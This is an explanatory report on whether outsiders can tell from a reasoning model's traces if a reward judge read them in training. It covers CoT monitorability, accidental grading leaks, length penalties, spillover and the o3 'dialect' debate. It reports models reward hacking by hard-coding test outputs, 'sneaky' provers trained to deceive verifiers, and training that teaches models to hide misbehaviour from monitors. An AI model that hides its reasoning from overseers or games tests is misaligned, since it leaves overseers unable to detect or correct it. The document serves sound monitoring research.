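# Can outsiders tell from a model's reasoning whether a reward judge read it in training?

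## How reasoning reaches a reward judge, and what outsiders can see

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made the format well known in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the later GPT models all produce traces. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that the model emits the trace and the answer in one stream, with a marker at the start of each, and a parser uses the markers to separate them.

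Safety researchers would like to use traces as a warning system. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, points out that models that exploit a flaw in a task often write beforehand that they will, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace, human or machine, can detect or predict the behaviour of interest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) picks out two aspects of it that a language model can easily rate, legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily a human reader can follow the text, though a legible trace can still be false or omit the step that mattered. The paper leaves for later work whether a machine could follow text that people cannot. Coverage is whether the text contains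 the reasoning that led to the answer.

How far anyone can trust a trace depends on how the developer trained the model, particularly on whether the reward judge could read the trace. The developer can look that up, but most outsiders can see only the trace, and often they can't see that either.

### One training episode

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen examples, which may include examples of reasoning. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model's starting point is its state when reinforcement learning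 begins, including its reasoning style.

An episode is one attempt at one task. The training system supplies a prompt, such as a programming exercise, and the model writes a reasoning trace and then an answer. Code then assembles the material for scoring. If the code cuts everything before the answer marker, the scorer receives only the answer. If it forwards the whole response, either by design or because nobody thought to cut the trace, the scorer receives the trace too.

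For some tasks, the scorer is a simple program that compares a number with the known solution or runs the submitted code against tests. Many tasks, such as writing a tactful letter, have no such check. For these, developers use a reward judge, which is either a reward model (a network trained on earlier verdicts to output a score) or an ordinary language model given a marking scheme and asked for a grade. Exposure means that a reward judge could read the trace when it scored an episode, by design or by accident. Outcome-only training rewards the final answer or result and does not score the trace.

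*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its own model, describes the last step in detail. The model answers each question 16 times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all 16 attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Those tokens include the trace, so outcome-only training shapes traces as well, but only through their usefulness. Wording that tends to come before right answers becomes more common, whatever else it reveals. Korbak and colleagues compare such a trace to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes without anybody grading them. They also warn that heavy outcome-based training may cause drift, a gradual change in words or their meanings that moves traces away from readable English.

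Letting a reward judge read a model's reasoning can make the model misbehave less or talk about it less, and the reward does not distinguish the two. Suppose four attempts at a programming exercise all submit the same cheat, code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Two of the four traces state the plan openly and two do not mention it. A judge that reads only the code gives all four the same mark, say 8 out of 10, so the algorithm learns nothing from comparing them. A judge that also reads the traces might give 8 to the two that do not mention the plan and 4 to the two that do. The average is then 6, the standard deviation is 2, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes traces that state the plan less likely and traces that omit it more likely, but the code is still the same cheat. If the group had included honest attempts with high marks, the update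 would also have favoured honest code to some extent.

DeepSeek trained R1 with one reward judge that read the reasoning and one that did not. For mathematics, coding and logic, the company used only rule-based rewards, because it had found that models learn to exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. For general requests, it trained two judges and assigned each prompt to one of them. The helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness judge scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, for risky or biased content. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second round of reinforcement learning, so a judge read R1's traces only on safety prompts during those steps.

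### Why it matters whether a judge was reading

If no judge reads a model's reasoning trace, the trace can reveal damaging information without lowering the model's reward. Korbak and colleagues write that it "may contain information that outputs are explicitly rewarded against displaying", such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* makes the same point by comparing the trace to private thought, since the model learns in training that it won't be punished for anything it writes there. If a judge does read the trace, the trace has to look good too, just as the model's other outputs do. The worry is that this will lower the admission rate, the share of a model's misbehaving episodes in which its trace states the misbehaviour.

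Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model reasons in writing. On hard enough tasks it has to, because the trace serves as its working memory, while on easier ones it merely tends to. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that training against the trace mostly weakens this tendency and does little to improve the model's ability to reason without writing anything down. If so, exposing the trace to a reward judge would remove passing remarks ("the tests look weak, I could just hard-code this") well before it removed a forty-step plan. Unfortunately, outsiders mostly have to rely on those passing remarks.

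### Five ways training can shape a trace

Training can change the prose of a reasoning trace by exposing the trace to a reward judge, but also through rule-based rewards, fine-tuning on selected traces, spillover and inheritance. A reader who finds a suspiciously tidy trace has to consider all of these.

Judges' exposure to reasoning varies in strength. DeepSeek instructed its harmlessness judge to evaluate the reasoning. In the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, the judges' input included the reasoning, which is weaker exposure because a judge instructed to grade the answer may ignore everything else. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that its judges largely ignored the reasoning. Judges that saw the reasoning agreed with judges that didn't about as often as two judges that didn't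 see it, given slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. Redwood accepts this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect. But two judges that didn't see the reasoning could plausibly disagree in 3% of cases, and if so, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of cases.

Whether an effect of 1% or less matters depends on the amount of training. Redwood assumes, lacking better evidence, that the effect scales linearly. On that assumption, if the trace moves the reward by a ten-thousandth of its normal spread, ten million episodes would change the trace about as much as a thousand episodes with a judge that scores only the trace. Frontier developers don't disclose how much reinforcement learning they do, so outsiders can't complete this calculation. The effect could also be uneven. A judge could ignore nearly every trace and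 penalize only the one in a thousand that mentions a goal of gaining power, which would barely change the average.

Rule-based rewards on the trace don't require anyone or any model to read it. DeepSeek rewarded its model for putting its reasoning between the right tags and for keeping to one language. The most common rule is a length penalty, since long traces cost money. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) uses a simple version, in which a correct answer earns 1 minus a small constant times the number of tokens, and a wrong answer earns nothing. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a small Llama model with a cruder version, which gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.005 per token whether the answer was right or wrong. In 50 steps, the average response to grade-school maths problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Training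 went that way because, on those averages, the expected reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 even as the model got worse at maths.

A length penalty can also make a trace less monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, for 200 steps with a length penalty. A second language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility. The geometric mean of the two ratings fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 steps and 3.480 after 200 on a set of hard science questions, and from 3.869 to 3.628 on competition mathematics. The drop is modest and the ratings came from a model, but no judge read the traces during training, so a terse trace with gaps could result from a length penalty alone.

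Developers can use supervised fine-tuning on filtered traces before or between rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style, because an earlier model trained without any had produced traces that were hard to read. Developers commonly filter such examples for readability, and some also remove traces that contain guesswork or muddled reasoning. This shapes style directly, so a model may already write neatly when reinforcement learning begins, without a reward having taught it to. Filtering can also affect candour. If a language model selects the examples and tends to reject traces that mention cheating, the cheating that gets through will mostly be in traces that don't mention it. The filtering model reads traces, but it isn't a reward judge, because it selects examples to imitate and doesn't set rewards.

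Spillover is a change in the trace caused by rewarding or penalising only the final output. The same network writes both, so training on the output can also change the trace, and experiments have measured this effect. Korbak and colleagues describe an indirect form in which people who rate answers may also see the traces. A reward model trained on their ratings then brings their preferences about traces into training, even though it never reads a trace. In Redwood's critique of Anthropic, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that effects of this sort explain more about Claude than the accidental exposure does. On this account, Claude models do not separate thinking from output very sharply and sometimes think in the output, which judges are supposed to read.

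Developers often start training a new model on text from an older one, and the new model picks up the older one's style of reasoning even if nothing in its own training rewards that style. Redwood notes in its review that OpenAI sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs, and worries that flaws acquired in one generation will be hard to trace in the next. An outsider who correctly recognises a judge's influence in a reasoning trace might therefore be seeing the effect of a judge used two models earlier.

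### What developers leave unstated

An outsider trying to tell these routes apart would want to know which judges received the trace, on what share of episodes and at what stage, whether any rule rewarded brevity or style, and where the fine-tuning traces came from. Developers rarely publish all of this. Papers on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often mention a reward model without describing its input. Closed developers publish system cards, long reports on a model's abilities and risks, where the subject may get one sentence or none. Anthropic (2025) released its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and only on 5 December added a paragraph clarifying that, as before, it had not trained on the chain of thought.

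A sentence like that states a policy, and the accidents show that a training run can depart from the policy. Redwood speculates that in Anthropic's case many teams were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could let the trace through to the scorer, and nobody had the job of checking them all. Checking would have taken little effort. A developer can change only the trace in finished episodes and see whether the reward changes. Reading the judge's exact input in 100 random episodes would also catch a large leak. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the share Anthropic reported in one incident, a sample of 100 has about a one in four thousand chance of missing them all. But it would nearly always miss a leak that affects one episode in ten thousand.

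Outsiders can run neither check, because they have neither the judge nor the episodes.

### What outsiders can read

Open-weight models give outsiders the most access to reasoning. Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss can read the full raw trace. But in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI tells people who build products on gpt-oss to show end users a summary instead of the raw trace, which may contain harmful content or repeat confidential instructions. A screenshot from someone's app may therefore contain no raw reasoning, so it matters where a sample came from even when the model is open.

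The main closed models now show at most a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide that covers Claude models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return it only if the developer asks for it. Several of these newer models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, says that developers can request a summary but cannot see the raw tokens. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, developers can get only "thought summaries".

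| Model | Raw trace | What a developer can get |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | Yes | The full text, when they run the model themselves |
| Claude (to Fable 5.2) | No | A summary by another model, off by default on newer models |
| GPT (5.5 generation) | No | A summary on request, and a count of reasoning tokens |
| Gemini (2.5 and 3 series) | No | A summary on request, and a count of thinking tokens |

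These policies have changed over time, which has confused outside discussion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its raw trace. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that it summarised only the longest traces, about 5% of them, and showed the rest in full. Later system cards dropped that statement. In an online discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, people who follow the field tried to explain why Claude's reasoning looked so natural, but could not agree on whether they were seeing the raw trace. One participant inferred from the old 5% figure that they probably were. Another cited Anthropic's documentation, which described the text as a summary.

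Outsiders cannot tell from a summary what style the raw reasoning was written in, because the summariser chooses the wording. If the raw trace switches between languages, drops its articles or uses a private word for "grader", the summariser can turn all of it into clean English and still keep the main ideas. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model is asked for the capital of France and returns a summary of more than seventy words, under a bold heading, about wanting to keep things brief and perhaps add a hint of Parisian charm. That prose is the summariser's, whatever the raw tokens looked like. The sample summary in Anthropic's guide is a few clipped lines of arithmetic with hardly a full sentence, but outsiders cannot tell with certainty from it how Claude reasons either.

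Summaries are also poor evidence of candour. OpenAI describes its production summariser as a model that "reviews and blocks harmful content", so the summariser may have removed an admission that was in the original reasoning. Anthropic notes that on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of displayed thinking are more detailed than the rest. A reader could mistake this for a change in the model's manner partway through its reasoning. Token counts are more reliable. OpenAI and Google both report how many tokens the hidden reasoning used, so an outsider can measure the length of a trace without seeing it.

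The reasons for hiding traces go back to o1. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison objected that he could no longer see how the model had handled a prompt. He took one of OpenAI's stated reasons, competitive advantage, to mean that rivals could train on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues want traces to stay informative but declined to recommend showing them to users. A developer whose traces are public has legal and reputational reasons to make them look safe, and the direct way to do that is to train the model to produce safe-looking traces.

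Outsiders otherwise see closed models' raw traces only in excerpts printed in papers and system cards. The best-known samples of o3's reasoning became public this way, in a study of scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Developers also report on traces they do not release in full. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning in its trace about how it will be graded or rewarded. An excerpt preserves the model's own wording, which a summary does not, but someone chose it, usually because it was striking, so readers can't tell from it what the other traces are like.

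## Two readings of polished reasoning

Outsiders have drawn many conclusions from the few raw traces they have, and they argue most about polish. The Claude samples are mostly full sentences in a patient, friendly voice, much like Claude's answers. OpenAI's o3 reasoned in clipped phrases full of stray words. Both models could solve hard problems, so the difficulty of the work doesn't explain the difference. One explanation is that a reward judge read Claude's traces during training and rewarded good prose.

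In spring 2026, researchers and bloggers on the forum LessWrong argued about how to interpret polished reasoning. Part of the discussion took place in the comments under 1a3orn's *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), which argues that strange-looking reasoning mostly imitates human shorthand. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study that published o3's traces, took polish as a sign that some training pressure had affected the trace. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, thought polish depended mostly on how the model already wrote when reinforcement learning began and on details of the training.

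"Polish" conflates two traits, legibility and being reader-directed. A trace is reader-directed if it contains things only a reader needs, such as a restated question, a courtesy, or an explanation of a term the model already knows. "Tests fail, linter complaining, check import" is legible but isn't addressed to anyone (a linter is a program that flags faults in code). "Let me take a careful look at why the linter is complaining" sounds like someone talking to a customer.

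Schoen calls the reader-directed style "HHH'd" English, after the aim of making assistants helpful, honest and harmless. Schoen argued against the view that models write this way by default, and both nostalgebraist and 1a3orn replied that they had never held it. So nobody in the dispute thinks that outcome-only training produces an assistant's manner by itself. They disagree about whether such training reduces ordinary legibility, and about how much shaping a developer must do to prevent that.

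### The case for hidden pressure

Schoen notes that outcome-only training rewards a trace when the answer is right, whether or not anyone else could follow the working. If a word slowly takes on a new meaning and the model uses it consistently, the answers stay right and nothing pushes the model back to the old meaning. Schoen compares this to the notes people write for themselves, and to how a language changes in a place cut off from other speakers. Another participant in the thread pointed out that people nearly always use language to talk to each other, which limits how much it changes, and that traces seem to lack this pressure.

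Much of 1a3orn's essay is an argument against the idea that models will invent a new language, and Schoen replied that "literally no one" was arguing for that. Schoen's claim is that familiar words drift in meaning. Schoen thinks this happens by default and already makes it harder for people to spot misbehaviour in a trace.

Schoen also assumes that every developer uses some kind of length penalty. A penalised model loses least by dropping the words that carry the least information, so it should at least start to compress its reasoning, writing "linter complaining" in place of "The linter is complaining". In Schoen's experience, Claude's traces lack even this compression. If training produces drift and compression when nobody interferes, and Claude's traces show neither, then something interfered. Schoen leaves open whether Anthropic did so deliberately or the effect spilled over from training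 on the answers.

Schoen applies the same inference to OpenAI, whose traces from the GPT-5 era read much more like an assistant's prose than o3's do. Schoen writes that this should make people suspect optimisation pressure. On 1a3orn's account, it would instead mean that OpenAI had fixed a fault in its training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed some reasoning traces to reward judges, and Redwood Research documented Anthropic's repeated leaks. Anyone who suspected exposure from the prose alone was therefore partly right. But the exposure doesn't establish that the judges caused the style, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that its own judges mostly ignored the traces.

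Greenblatt at first disagreed with Schoen about Claude but later came to agree in part. Greenblatt guesses that every Claude model so far has, in effect, been substantially trained on its chain of thought, through spillover and inheritance from older models' traces.

Greenblatt's version is easier to defend than a claim of direct exposure, because spillover has some experimental support. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in toy environments, training against a monitor that saw only the output was enough to make models hide things in their reasoning too. If Greenblatt is right, an outsider can correctly infer training pressure from Claude's polished reasoning and still not know whether a reward judge ever read a trace.

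The premise about compression is weaker than it looks. A model can satisfy a length penalty by taking fewer steps while still writing each one in full, and 1a3orn remarked that Claude's traces seem shorter than o3's as well as clearer. The summariser would also restore a missing "the" or "is". Schoen's impression came from system cards and using the models, so the lack of compression is good evidence only for traces known to be raw, such as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

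### An experiment from before reasoning models

As evidence that outcome-only training damages prose, Schoen cited a study that OpenAI published two months before o1. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. The models had no separate hidden trace. They wrote out a solution ending with an answer, so the solution was both their working and their output.

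The model's solutions were readable at the start. The researchers had lightly fine-tuned it on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. They then rewarded it only for a correct final answer, which a program checked, and penalized it slightly for moving away from the starting model, as is common. Accuracy rose, and the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became "largely unintelligible" even though the answers were still right.

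To measure the effect, the researchers recruited 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. The solutions came from the starting model and from steps 3,000 and 7,000 of training, with a balance of correct and incorrect ones. The researchers excluded four judges who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements in this and a related comparison. People were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions than on the starting model's, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, a summary for general readers, reports nearly twice as many errors.

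The second half of the study added a reader, a much smaller model called the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, then learned to write solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, retraining the verifier each time on the new solutions.

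In this report's terms, the verifier is a reward judge that reads the reasoning. When the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, the helpful solutions stayed coherent throughout training. By the end, people could check them as well as they could check the starting model's solutions, and the solutions were much more accurate. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

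This is close to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute about Claude. The same starting model's reasoning became hard to read when training rewarded only correct answers, but stayed readable when a judge read it. The result also counts against the idea that a readable starting point is enough to keep reasoning readable, since the model trained only on correctness had one and was constrained to stay close to it.

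The experiment supports drift, but it supports the rest of Schoen's picture less well. The solutions got longer, so compression was not the cause. Longer solutions are harder to check in 45 seconds however clearly they are written, so some of the extra errors may be due to length alone. The researchers trained on one fairly easy dataset for thousands of steps, and they note that they could have stopped earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read. A developer who trains on varied tasks might get quite different results.

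Training with a judge that read the reasoning did not always produce good prose, either. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable. One printed solution repeatedly promises to introduce useful notations that will help explain useful concepts, then gives a person's age in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause in either case. Still, the results mean that an outsider can't infer from rough prose that no judge read the reasoning.

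Good prose was not a sign of honest work in this study. As training went on, the sneaky solutions lost their obvious blunders and kept one small flaw in otherwise sound working. In a pilot, ten human judges caught fewer of the later sneaky solutions, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The sneaky role was an explicit instruction to deceive, which isn't how developers train their products. But the same reward for being convincing also kept the helpful solutions clear.

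Later work suggests that the tax is avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model purely for correctness and a separate "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that is easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar, partly because they worried that pressure on the chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. A developer could then show people readable text without putting that pressure on the chain of thought.

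### The case for the starting point

nostalgebraist begins by asking which model is the odd one out. Schoen treats Claude's readable prose as the thing to explain. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several other families, and found all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had far more reinforcement learning. On this view it is o3 that is "uniquely illegible".

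If o3's style were what training produces when nobody intervenes, some other developer should have reached it by following a simple recipe and ignoring legibility. nostalgebraist finds it surprising that none has. He allows that o3's traces may have been under much less pressure than every other model's, which would explain the difference, but he wants evidence about what pressure each model received before accepting that.

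He says there's little evidence about what makes traces more or less legible. He doubts that the need to solve problems constrains style very much at current levels of ability, because many ways of writing lead to the same answers. Style can then depend on the starting point and on "messy details" of the training.

If a model starts out writing ordinary prose, its reasoning could stay readable through later training, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes, and such a model rarely writes anything strange. Suppose a strange word appears in one attempt in 10,000 and has no effect on the answer. With 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's method, the word turns up for about one question in 625, and updates for and against it roughly cancel over time. If the word instead appears in one attempt in ten, it turns up for about 81% of questions, so random updates have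 far more opportunities to make it more or less common.

That slows drift but doesn't prevent it. Ten million attempts would still contain about a thousand uses of the rare word, and a word that helps even slightly will spread. Researchers at Meta described a related effect in their report on an open code model, where gibberish tends to decline early in reinforcement learning because it lowers the reward, but can increase later if a few garbled attempts succeed. nostalgebraist accepted this as some evidence that training can reinforce gibberish, but he didn't think it explained why some leading models are more legible than others.

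1a3orn's main explanation is midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train on selected material, often including reasoning traces. Developers may alternate midtraining and reinforcement learning several times, so one model's odd traces will probably make the next model's odd too. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models on o3's traces. In that case, treating the strange words in later GPT models as evidence for drift beyond o3's would be "double-counting".

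Another participant asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the strange traces first. 1a3orn didn't know, but guessed that OpenAI had filtered lightly and was cautious about filtering more heavily. The participant suggested that almost every o3 trace may have contained something odd, leaving no clean set to use. Both explanations are possible, but outsiders can't check them.

1a3orn also argues that because strange and repetitive reasoning uses extra tokens, commercial pressure and a well-designed training procedure should both discourage it. On this view, the worst of o3's prose is a defect, and a better set-up would have improved both its performance and its English. This argument applies to wasteful reasoning, but Schoen is worried about efficient shorthand and familiar words with new meanings, which it doesn't address.

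For a time, Claude seemed to be a test case for the starting-point reading. nostalgebraist understood Anthropic to have said that it rewarded reasoning traces directly in earlier models and stopped with the 4.5 generation, but still fine-tuned the newer models on older models' traces before reinforcement learning. If training makes reasoning harder to read whenever nobody penalises bad prose, the newer models' reasoning should have been less legible than their predecessors'. nostalgebraist saw no such decline and suggested that the older traces had "inoculated" the newer models.

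The disclosures spoiled the test because they showed that judges had read some traces in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were supposed to be unexposed. Schoen argued that people should now put less weight on the starting-point explanation. nostalgebraist replied that judges that saw a small share of traces, with no instructions about them, would not obviously have made the traces much more legible. He pointed to o3, where OpenAI fine-tuned the traces directly during safety training and they apparently got worse. Schoen objected that this confuses imitating selected examples with being rewarded by a judge, and the two need not have the same effect.

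I think nostalgebraist has the better of it on the strength of the exposure.

Leaking 8% of the reasoning to judges with no instructions about style, as happened with Mythos Preview, puts only weak pressure on how a model writes, and Claude wrote readable prose before the leak. But his test needed models whose reasoning no judge had read, and after the disclosures only the 4.5 generation still qualified.

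The best-known comparison of legibility across model families has not settled the matter. Jozdien (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found Claude notably more legible than DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, which seemed to support Schoen. When nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company, most of R1's illegibility disappeared. Jozdien conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but added that Schoen's claims "still hold up pretty well" without the paper.

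### Whether either reading could turn out wrong

Late in the exchange, nostalgebraist turned from particular models to the question of what could count against Schoen's view. Schoen treats illegible reasoning as support for the view that models write illegibly without countermeasures, and explains legible reasoning from the same model by saying that the developer used, or may have used, countermeasures. By that rule, no trace from any model could count against the view. nostalgebraist's example was R1, which Schoen had cited as illegible and later set aside as legible only because DeepSeek had intervened.

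Suppose an outsider thinks the two readings equally likely, and that 70% of developers do something that keeps traces readable. Suppose also that the other 30% would produce models with strange traces if the pressure reading is right, and that 10% of all developers would if the starting-point reading is right. One model with strange traces then raises the probability of the pressure reading from 50% to 75%, while one with readable traces lowers it from 50% to 44%. Each readable model is therefore only weak evidence for the starting-point reading, but a long list of them would outweigh o3 if the models were independent.

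Now suppose that 90% of developers intervene. Both readings then predict strange traces from the other 10%, so readable models are no longer evidence against the pressure reading, and o3 is no longer evidence for it. Schoen can't assume that nearly all developers use countermeasures and still treat o3's style alone as strong support.

Schoen replied that the R1 example mixed up two models. The relevant case, Schoen argued, is R1-Zero, the hard-to-read predecessor, and R1's better prose is what one would expect after DeepSeek's fine-tuning and language reward. This is a fair answer about R1. It also implies that the pressure reading would fail if a long outcome-only run stayed readable with no intervention on the trace and no spillover. Schoen said there was no evidence of any such run.

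Schoen made a similar complaint about the other side, saying that whenever a model writes strangely, the defenders of the starting point blame some fault peculiar to that model's training. Schoen compared this to "adding epicycles", the extra circles that astronomers once used to rescue a failing theory of the planets. The defenders always give their explanation afterwards, and it relies on a guess about a training set-up that nobody outside has seen. It could not have predicted, for example, that one of OpenAI's Codex models would start mixing foreign words into its English. Schoen asked 1a3orn what evidence would change 1a3orn's mind.

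nostalgebraist did offer something firmer than a new fault for every model. He thinks that OpenAI's models have a general tendency to pick up verbal habits and overuse them, in their answers as well as in their traces. His examples were o3's unusual typography, and a GPT-5.2 chat model that kept announcing, often in a heading, that it wanted to say something gently but firmly. The strange Codex traces fit that pattern, though he admitted that he was explaining them after the fact. He also made a prediction: he would be surprised if Claude ever became as illegible as o3, or if the gap between the two companies ever closed. He was less sure about OpenAI's side of it, and in the later exchange he listed newer OpenAI models as "arguably" readable.

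A third position, which nostalgebraist described without quite adopting, is that the evidence may be so partial and confounded that everyone is "reading patterns into tea leaves". If so, he wrote, people should stop drawing conclusions from it, and stop arguing about who ought to change their mind over Anthropic's accidents. Schoen takes a similar position on Gemini and Grok, whose training is undisclosed, and says they should count as no evidence either way. Another participant asked for evidence of illegibility from outside OpenAI and had not yet seen any that held up.

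The agnostic position is reasonable for a closed model whose training nobody has described. Developers choose the starting point, the length penalty and the judge's input together, so a readable trace could come from any of them. But the position goes too far if it also dismisses documented training runs. In the maths experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the starting point was fixed, and the prose changed when the reward did. This one small experiment doesn't show how often that happens in larger models, but it is evidence that the reward can affect the prose.

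### Where the predictions differ

The most informative test would use a model that learned to reason from an older model's polished traces and then went through long outcome-only training. If Schoen is right, the polish should fade during that training. If nostalgebraist and 1a3orn are right, it could last for generations of models. Greenblatt's view also allows it to last, with spillover renewing it. A developer could test this by publishing randomly chosen raw traces from the beginning, middle and end of such a run. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell whether its polish survived from the older model's traces or was recently added by a reward judge.

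| Model | If polish comes from pressure | If polish comes from the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| No judge read its traces, and no other pressure reached them | Words drift, and a length penalty clips the sentences. Lasting polish would count against this reading. | The style stays near the starting point. A readable start usually stays readable, and strange prose points to something particular in the set-up. |
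| A judge read its traces | Prose becomes or stays readable and assistant-like, more so with more exposure. | Little change if the judge saw few traces and had no instructions about them. Strong, deliberate grading could still change the style. |
| It learned from an earlier model's traces, and no judge read its own | It begins with the earlier model's style, then drifts unless spillover or other pressure continues. | It keeps the earlier model's style, whether polished or strange, through much of its own training. |

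## The dialect of o3 before and after safety training

OpenAI's o3 comes closest to the test just described, because outside researchers have read its raw traces from several points in training. According to the o3 system card, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the model to reason about the company's safety policies when a prompt might be unsafe. This method includes supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so it directly affects how the model writes them. OpenAI trained o3 for capability first and then for safety, and its traces from before and after safety training differ.

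### Clipped grammar, shifted words and loops

People who call o3's traces unreadable may mean any of three features. The mildest is clipped grammar. The model drops articles and subjects, as in "Accept if you answer incorrectly enough to not exceed threshold", and writes "Myself want to pass" instead of "I want to pass". This slows readers down but rarely hides the meaning.

Shifted words are ordinary words that the model uses with its own meaning. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" can all refer to whatever checks or scores its work. Loops are strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", which the released o3 sometimes repeats many times. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a trace in which o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and returns to the task.

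A word whose meaning has shifted is harder to notice than a loop, because the sentence can still seem clear. "Redwood" is the best example. METR, an organisation that evaluates new models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly named Redwood Research as the tester. The researchers who later studied o3's training doubted that this was a simple mistake. In the traces they examined, "Redwood" could mean almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, and it appeared more often than "OpenAI". It even appeared beside what may have been imaginary tasks about mine safety. A monitor that took the name literally would record that the model had a false belief about who was running the test, when the model may have meant only "one of those safety tests".

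People who have read many of these traces disagree about what "Myself" means. OpenAI's models reason in an "analysis" channel and answer in a "final" channel, and Schoen thinks "Myself" is often the persona that does the reasoning, as distinct from ChatGPT. His clearest examples come from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The model reasons that its opponent is probably ChatGPT, that ChatGPT has been trained to cooperate, and that "Myself" can therefore defect. nostalgebraist had the same idea when he first saw the word, but became less sure because "I" or "we" could replace it in most of the examples he had seen. Schoen concedes that the tests make the question harder to settle, because every system prompt begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT.

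### How common the words are

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported the first systematic word counts. It compared how often each word appeared in the traces and in ordinary web text collected by 2017, and looked for extreme outliers. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. At that ratio, a word that normally occurs once in ten million words would occur about six times in every thousand.

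In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen said that these words started at roughly their web-text rates and became far more common over capability training. He also said that they appeared even more often, per token of reasoning, on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than on the tests of scheming. The words therefore aren't a code for deceit, and a monitor that treated "overshadow" as a sign of dishonesty would raise many of its alarms on chemistry problems.

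The low starting rates also matter to the dispute about polish. These words were rare in o3's early traces, so something during capability training made them common, and o3 did not simply carry an odd style into reinforcement learning. The cause could still be a peculiarity of OpenAI's set-up, as 1a3orn and nostalgebraist suspect.

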